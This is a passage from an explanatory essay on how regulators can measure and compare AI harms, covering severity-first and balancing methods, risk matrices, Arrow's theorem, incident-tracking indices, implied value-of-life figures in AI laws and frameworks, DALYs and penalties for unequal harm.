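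A balancing analysis also considers what the system is for and what regulation would cost companies and public authorities. Gasiola and colleagues think the Act largely works this way. For example, it bans software that infers workers' emotions but allows it for medical or safety reasons. Under their method, officials would weigh all of this and choose the lightest regulation that keeps the remaining risk acceptable. But the calculation compares expected risk with costs that companies will state in euros, so the missing unit is still a problem unless officials do the weighing by judgement.

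Under a severity-first approach, officials ask whether the possible harm is grave enough to matter, and estimate its probability only if it is. With a cut-off of 50, they would examine the border system and drop the job advertisements. The low probability of harm from the border system could then justify a lighter response, such as mandatory safeguards instead of a ban. If officials assessed probability first, they might never examine the border system.

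Gasiola and colleagues favour combining severity-first with balancing. They could emphasise one practical advantage of the severity-first part more: officials only have to decide which side of a line a harm falls on, so they need neither a price nor exact distances between scores. Officials also don't have to estimate probabilities for thousands of minor systems. The drawback is that small harms can add up, and a severity test applied to each one separately would miss the total. Gasiola and colleagues mention social media posts, each of which may affect a user's mental health only slightly.

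Their main legal evidence is the ban on police use of live face recognition and similar biometric identification in public places. With some exceptions, the ban applies without any estimate of how likely harm is, which they take as a sign that severity comes first. But multiplying probability by severity could also give a high score and so explain the ban, because a camera that scans every passer-by is certain to interfere with their privacy.

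### Who chooses the method

The choice of method matters partly because companies do some of the classifying. A company whose product is on the high-risk list can avoid the requirements if it concludes that its system poses no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies pick whichever interpretation gives them the lowest risk rating.

A company can make a risk look small by choosing how to present its probability. If a chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm in each conversation, its maker can truthfully call harm extremely unlikely. But over five million conversations a year, the chance of at least one such harm is over 99%. Testing less can also make a chatbot look safer. A company that checks 1,000 conversations and finds no harm could report a probability of zero, while a cautious statistician would allow for a true rate as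 high as 0.3%, or 15,000 harmful conversations a year. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations, so that a company cannot show regulators only the most favorable one.

Gasiola and colleagues cite several scholars who doubt that anyone can measure harm to a fundamental right without contradiction. Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave see fundamental rights as moral boundaries on what governments and companies may do. On this view, a company that violates someone's right cannot defend itself by showing that the violation was improbable. Gasiola and colleagues answer that the EU has to sort AI systems somehow unless it regulates all of them equally. This is a good argument for grading risks, but it does not show that every violation is acceptable at a low enough probability. They concede that harm to the core of a right always outweighs the system's purpose.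 The doubters they cite include Gianclaudio Malgieri and Cristiana Santos, who have nonetheless proposed ways to assess how severe an interference is, using both objective evidence and the victim's own perception.

Researchers can measure a good deal about a right without pricing it. In *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025) adapt United Nations principles for business to test AI models, considering how severe a harm would be, how many people it would affect and how likely it is. In a trial, they had five language models write news stories about Donald Trump's false claim, in a 2024 presidential debate, that Haitian immigrants in Ohio were eating people's pets. A model could fail readers by repeating the claim without saying it was false, leaving it out, or denying it without evidence. Researchers can count such failures, but someone still has to judge how much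 worse one kind is than another.

Raman and colleagues deliberately leave one of the UN's criteria, whether the harm can be put right, out of the models' scores because it depends on who uses the model. A newspaper whose editors check every line may catch the false claim before publication, while a website that publishes the same text automatically could spread it to thousands of readers, including the neighbours of the people it accuses.

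## Adding up harms without a common unit

Officials who refuse to put a price on a harm can still rank it. Many scales for AI harm sort incidents into levels such as minor, serious and catastrophic. These ordinal scales give the order of severity but not the distance between levels, so nobody can add up harms without first deciding how far apart the levels are.

Suppose AI system A causes one level-5 harm and one level-1 harm, while system B causes two level-4 harms. Which system is worse depends on the scores given to the levels.

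| Scores for levels 1 to 5 | System A (levels 5 and 1) | System B (levels 4 and 4) | Worse system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6 | 8 | B |
| 1, 2, 3, 10, 100 | 101 | 20 | A |

Both sets of scores rank the harms in the same order. Under the first, a level-5 harm is 25% worse than a level-4 harm, and under the second it is ten times as bad. If level 5 means a death and level 4 means a broken leg, most people would probably find the second set more sensible, but the ranking alone gives no reason to prefer either.

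Some comparisons come out the same whatever scores the severity levels are given. A system with one level-5 and one level-4 harm is worse than B, because its worst harm is more severe than B's and its other harm is as severe as B's other harm. The comparison between A and B depends on the scores, because A has the more severe worst harm but B has the more severe second harm.

### Risk matrices

Many organisations rate risks with a risk matrix, a grid with levels of probability along one side and levels of severity along the other. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a matrix can rate the smaller of two risks as the larger. For example, a two-by-two grid might split probability at 50% and severity at 50 points out of 100. It rates a risk as low if both values are in the lower half, medium if one is in the upper half, and high if both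 are. A 60% chance of a 15-point harm has an expected harm of 9 points and counts as medium. A 40% chance of a 35-point harm has an expected harm of 14 points but counts as low.

Such errors are most likely when the most common harms are also the mildest, as is probably true of many AI risks. Cox found that a matrix can then do worse than choosing at random. He also calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

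A finer grid reduces the errors but does not remove them. The UK Government's *UK National Risk Register 2025* (2025) uses a five-by-five grid for national emergencies. A 5–25% chance scores 4 for likelihood, a 1–5% chance scores 3, and a cost in billions of pounds scores 4 for impact. On that grid, a 6% chance of losing £1.2 billion ranks above a 4% chance of losing £9 billion, although the first has an expected loss of £72 million and the second £360 million.

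The register also measures the likelihood of malicious attacks over two years and of accidents over five, but scores both on the same scale. A cyberattack with a 10% chance over two years gets the same score as a flood with a 10% chance over five, even though the attack is about two and a half times as likely in any one year. The register's main purpose is to help planners prepare for consequences that many emergencies share, and these errors matter less for that than they would if a government used the grid to divide a budget.

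### Why rankings are hard to merge

A regulator could rank AI systems separately on each type of harm, which avoids comparing deaths with leaked records. But a single overall list requires merging the rankings, and majority rule can fail to produce a consistent order. Suppose the order from worst to best is A, B, C for physical harm, B, C, A for privacy and C, A, B for financial loss. A is worse than B on two of the three harms, B is worse than C on two, and C is worse than A on two, so no system is the worst overall.

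Adding up places in the rankings avoids circles, but the order of two systems can then depend on whether a third is included. Suppose the order from worst to best is A, B, C on three types of harm and B, C, A on two others. On each type, the worst system gets 3 points, the next 2 and the best 1. B gets 12 points in total and A gets 11, so B is ranked worse than A. If C's developer then withdraws it, the worse of the two remaining systems on each type gets 2 points and the other gets 1. A now gets 8 points and B gets 7, so A is ranked worse even though neither system has changed.

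The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no cleverer method solves the problem. His theorem was about merging voters' rankings of candidates, but the same logic applies to rankings of AI systems by type of harm. With three or more systems, no method of merging the rankings into one consistent order can meet all of these conditions:

- It works whatever the separate rankings are.
- A system that is worse than another on every count is worse overall.
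- The order of two systems depends only on how they rank against each other.
- No single type of harm always decides the result.

The theorem applies only to methods that use the rankings alone. A regulator can avoid this limit by saying how much worse one system is than another on a scale that the different harms share, but that requires prices or some other set of weights. Otherwise the regulator must give up one of the conditions or accept an overall ranking that leaves some systems unranked against each other.

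### Three tools for AI incidents

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates incidents from a public database on 13 types of harm, each with five levels from Negligible to Catastrophic. Ten of the types come from CSET's framework, and the other three are psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation. A language model assigns the levels from reports of each incident. According to MIT, its ratings match the consensus of human experts about as closely as two experts' ratings match each other. One incident can count under several types. The tracker leaves out harms that build up across many events, such as lost jobs.

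Readers don't need weights to use these counts if they look at one type of harm at a time. They do need weights to compare types, because they have to decide whether a level-4 privacy harm is as bad as a level-4 injury. If they assume it is, they are relying on whoever defined the levels.

*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) reduces rankings to one score for each type of harm. It uses 816 expert annotations of AI incidents, which record the type of harm and which of nine groups it affected, such as users, workers or vulnerable people. The paper ranks the groups by severity, so a harm's severity depends on who suffered it, not on how badly they were hurt. The score, called AIH, lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when more of the incidents affect high-ranked groups. Political and physical harms scored highest.

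To calculate AIH, the researchers plot each group's rank against the cumulative share of incidents and measure the area under the curve. They argue that this avoids assuming equal distances between ranks, but the area works out as:

AIH = (average rank − ½) / number of groups

An average rank treats every step between ranks as equal. With three groups, a harm that always falls on the middle group has an average rank of 2 and scores 0.5, and so does a harm that falls equally often on the lowest and highest groups. Anyone who thinks harm to the highest group is far worse than harm to the others would reject that tie. Vei and colleagues report that their results stayed stable when they reordered the groups or added errors to the annotations. This is useful evidence, but reordering the groups doesn't test the effect of changing the distances between them.

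*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) applied AIH and a new method to 1,498 incidents from the MIT tracker. This time the ratings describe how bad each harm was. Each incident has separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm across ten types. Among direct harms, malicious content had the highest AIH score (0.3588) and environmental harm the lowest (0.2499). By the formula above, these scores correspond to average ratings of about 1.65 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 5.

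The new method almost reverses that order. It counts how many incidents fall at each of the five positive levels for direct, indirect and inferred harm. It then measures how unevenly the counts are spread, using versions of the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. On the simpler version, environmental harm ranks first with 0.4612 and malicious content ranks last with 0.3592.

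The reversal happens because this index does not depend on which levels are severe. A type of harm would score 0.4619 whether all its ratings were at level 5 or all were at level 1. Environmental harm scores close to that figure because almost all its ratings are at level 1, which in the MIT tracker includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. It therefore tops the list mainly because the recorded incidents rarely involved it.

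Giudici and colleagues acknowledge that a high index value does not in itself mean greater severity, but suggest that the top categories may deserve a closer look when officials set priorities. The index is a poor basis for setting priorities. Omitting severity weights is not neutral, because it makes a catastrophe count for no more than a trivial incident. The index also counts each incident once, whether it hurt one person or thousands.

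### Exchange rates implied by thresholds

Laws and company policies on AI disasters often list a number of deaths alongside a sum of money. Dividing the sum by the number of deaths gives an implied exchange rate between the two.

California's SB 53 covers risks that an advanced AI model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. An earlier draft set the thresholds at 100 people and $1 billion, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. New York's RAISE Act began with the same thresholds as that draft, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The state amended the act in March 2026, and Anterola and colleagues report that its thresholds match those of SB 53. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE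 Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out the company's own approach to the most serious risks, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, uses a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage.

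| Rule | People | Money | Implied rate per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, earlier draft | 100 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $10 million |
| SB 53, final version | 50 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $20 million |
| RAISE Act, original version | 100 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $10 million |
| RAISE Act, amended version | 50 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $20 million |
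| OpenAI, legal duties | 50 killed | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI, severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About $100 million |

The last rate is very imprecise. It would be $22 million per person if the figures were 9,000 people and $200 billion, but $450 million if they were 2,000 people and $900 billion. The $20 million rate is somewhat above the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, which is $14.2 million. But the two state laws count a serious injury the same as a death, whereas the department values an injury it classes as "serious" at about $1.5 million, so the laws' implied rate for such injuries is about 13 times as high.

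The UK register gives example ranges of deaths and economic costs for each level of impact. The table shows the lowest cost at each level divided by the lowest number of deaths.

| Impact level | Deaths | Economic cost | Implied rate per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | Millions of pounds | £1 million |
| 2 | 9–40 | Tens of millions | £1.1 million |
| 3 | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions | £2.4 million |
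| 4 | 201–1,000 | Billions | £5 million |
| 5 | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions | £10 million |

The rate rises tenfold because the number of deaths grows about fivefold from one level to the next, while the cost grows tenfold. This probably reflects a preference for round numbers more than a belief that each death matters more in a large disaster. The register also treats about two casualties as equal to one death, and it counts illness, injury and effects on mental health as casualties. By contrast, the US Department of Transportation values a minor injury at 0.003 of a death.

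The overall score also depends on how officials combine the dimensions of impact. An older edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies*, averaged five scores. The most severe consequences across seven dimensions now drive the impact score, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Suppose one emergency scores 5 for deaths and 1 on four other dimensions, and another scores 3 on all five. The second looks worse if officials average the scores (3 against 1.8), but the first looks worse if they take the highest score (5 against 3).

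Legislators could object that they never meant to trade deaths against dollars. SB 53 sets two separate triggers and does not add them together. An incident that killed 49 people and destroyed $990 million of property would meet neither, even though the total harm would be almost $2 billion if each death were valued at $20 million. California also halved the number of people needed to meet the first trigger between drafts but left the $1 billion unchanged, which suggests that nobody derived one figure from the other. Neither California's law nor New York's puts a charge on harm. Cooley describes both as focused on transparency and reporting, and New York's amendment removed a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

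The objection is convincing for the two laws, so it would be wrong to quote $20 million as California's value of a life. The triggers still affect priorities, because the definition covers a foreseeable accident that would destroy $1.1 billion of property but not one that would kill 40 people. The single-incident rule also excludes most high-volume fraud, however large the yearly total. The objection is weaker against the UK register, which puts deaths and costs on the same five levels so that planners can compare emergencies on one grid.

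### Comparing four versions of one system

There are several ways to compare harms without pricing them all, and each leaves different questions open. Suppose a hospital is choosing between four versions of an AI system that helps manage patients' care. The versions bring the same benefits, and tests predict these harms each year:

| Version | Deaths | Patients whose records leak | Money lost |
|---|---|---|---|
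| P | 4 | 20,000 | $10 million |
| Q | 5 | 30,000 | $12 million |
| R | 2 | 400,000 | $10 million |
| S | 3 | 20,000 | $60 million |

The hospital could publish this table. Reporting harms side by side loses no information and lets people judge each harm with the others in view, which changed the museum visitors' answers about coral reefs and cancer. But the table doesn't show which version to choose. Two managers could read it and reach opposite decisions, and one manager could weigh deaths against leaks differently next year without noticing.

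A stricter rule ranks one version above another only if it is at least as good on every count and better on at least one. P beats Q under this rule, but the other five pairs remain undecided. The rule settles fewer pairs as the number of harms grows. If the rankings on different harms are unrelated, it settles one pair in four with three types of harm, and only one in 4,096 with the 13 types in the MIT tracker. A version that is worse on one harm is often worse on others, so the rule would settle more pairs than this in practice, but it would still leave many undecided.

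Absolute limits can settle some decisions about harms that have no common unit. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) urge governments and developers to set thresholds for risks they will not tolerate, with a safety margin for errors in the estimates. Their categories include discrimination and socioeconomic disruption as well as weapons and cyberattacks, because limits based only on dangerous capabilities can miss slower damage to society. They recommend setting "good, not perfect" thresholds now instead of waiting for precise ones.

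If the hospital allowed at most three deaths a year, it would reject P and Q. It would still have to choose between R and S, and the limit may have ruled out a better option than S. S prevents one more death than P but costs $50 million more, and the hospital might save more lives by spending that money elsewhere. Limits are best suited to harms that almost no benefit could justify, and they don't help when every option breaks one.

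Explicit weights can rank all four versions, and ranges can be enough to narrow the choice. Suppose the hospital's managers accept the HHS range for the value of preventing a death, $6.6 million to $21.5 million, and agree that each leaked record does between $10 and $100 of harm. S is worse than the other three at every combination of values in these ranges. Since P also beats Q, the choice is between P and R. Compared with P, R prevents two deaths but leaks 380,000 more records. At $14.2 million a death, R is the better choice if each leaked record does less than about $75 of harm.

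Ranges of weights are probably the most useful of these methods because they show which disagreements affect the decision. The managers can stop arguing about S and find out how a leak affects patients. Critics can fairly say that the weights are still prices. Someone who thinks deaths and leaks should never be traded against each other would object even if the weights were expressed without money, for example by treating one death as equal to 190,000 leaks.

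Health units avoid money for one large class of harms. Public health researchers use disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which combine early death with time spent in poor health:

DALYs = deaths × years of life lost per death + cases × disability weight × years of illness per case

A death that shortens someone's life by 40 years counts as 40 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). So do 100 cases of an illness that lasts two years and has a disability weight of 0.2. A regulator could use this unit to compare a chatbot that gives fatal advice with one that worsens many users' depression.

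DALYs could also change the hospital's view of P and R. If P's four victims would each have lived another eight years, their deaths amount to 32 DALYs. If R's two victims were children who would each have lived another 70 years, their deaths amount to 140. P would then be better than R on health as well as on leaks. But DALYs don't provide a way to convert leaked records or dollars into years of life, so the hospital still can't use them to rank P and S. They also depend on judgements about how bad each illness is, which researchers obtain by asking people to compare states of health.

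### Combining harms to different people

A total of deaths or DALYs also ignores how the harm is divided. Beckers and colleagues discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Alastair Norcross about three events:

- One person dies early.
- Five million people have moderate headaches.
- Five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of death.

Norcross argues that most people consider one death worse than any number of headaches. They also consider small risks of death to many people worse than one death, if the risks come from a poisonous gas. Yet the headaches seem worse than the risks, since people will drive to buy a painkiller even if the trip carries a one-in-a-million risk of death. These judgements form a circle, so no way of totalling the harms can match all of them.

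Beckers and colleagues reply that people are judging two different risks, treating the familiar danger of driving as zero and exaggerating the unfamiliar danger of gas. Giving the probabilities different weights removes the circle. This is a plausible account of what people think, but a doubtful guide for a regulator because the chance of death is the same in both cases. A regulator who copied these weights would be too lenient with a dangerous navigation app that felt familiar and too strict with a safer product that felt strange.

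One proposal accounts for unfair distributions of harm by adding a fixed penalty to the total. The regulator lists in advance the groups that a policy should not single out, and applies the penalty if the average harm in any of those groups exceeds the population average by more than a set margin.

Suppose 100,000 people apply for jobs through one of two AI hiring tools. Tool X does 1,000 units of harm, spread evenly, for an average of 0.01 per person. Tool Y does 900 units, all to 5,000 disabled applicants, for an average of 0.18 within that group. With a margin of 0.1, only Y incurs the penalty. A penalty of 200 units raises Y's total to 1,100, which makes X the better tool, but a penalty of 50 units raises it only to 950, so Y is still better.

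The penalty is the same size whether a tool harms one listed group or several. If every available tool harms a listed group, the penalty cancels out and the choice depends only on the plain sum. Applicants whom an algorithm marks down for an obscure reason, such as using an old web browser, get no protection unless someone has listed them as a group.

A regulator could instead multiply the harm to each disabled applicant by a weight, so that the adjustment grows with the harm. Tool Y would then be worse than Tool X at any weight above about 1.12. Two officials who agreed on every fact could still choose different tools if one used a weight of 1.05 and the other used 1.5.
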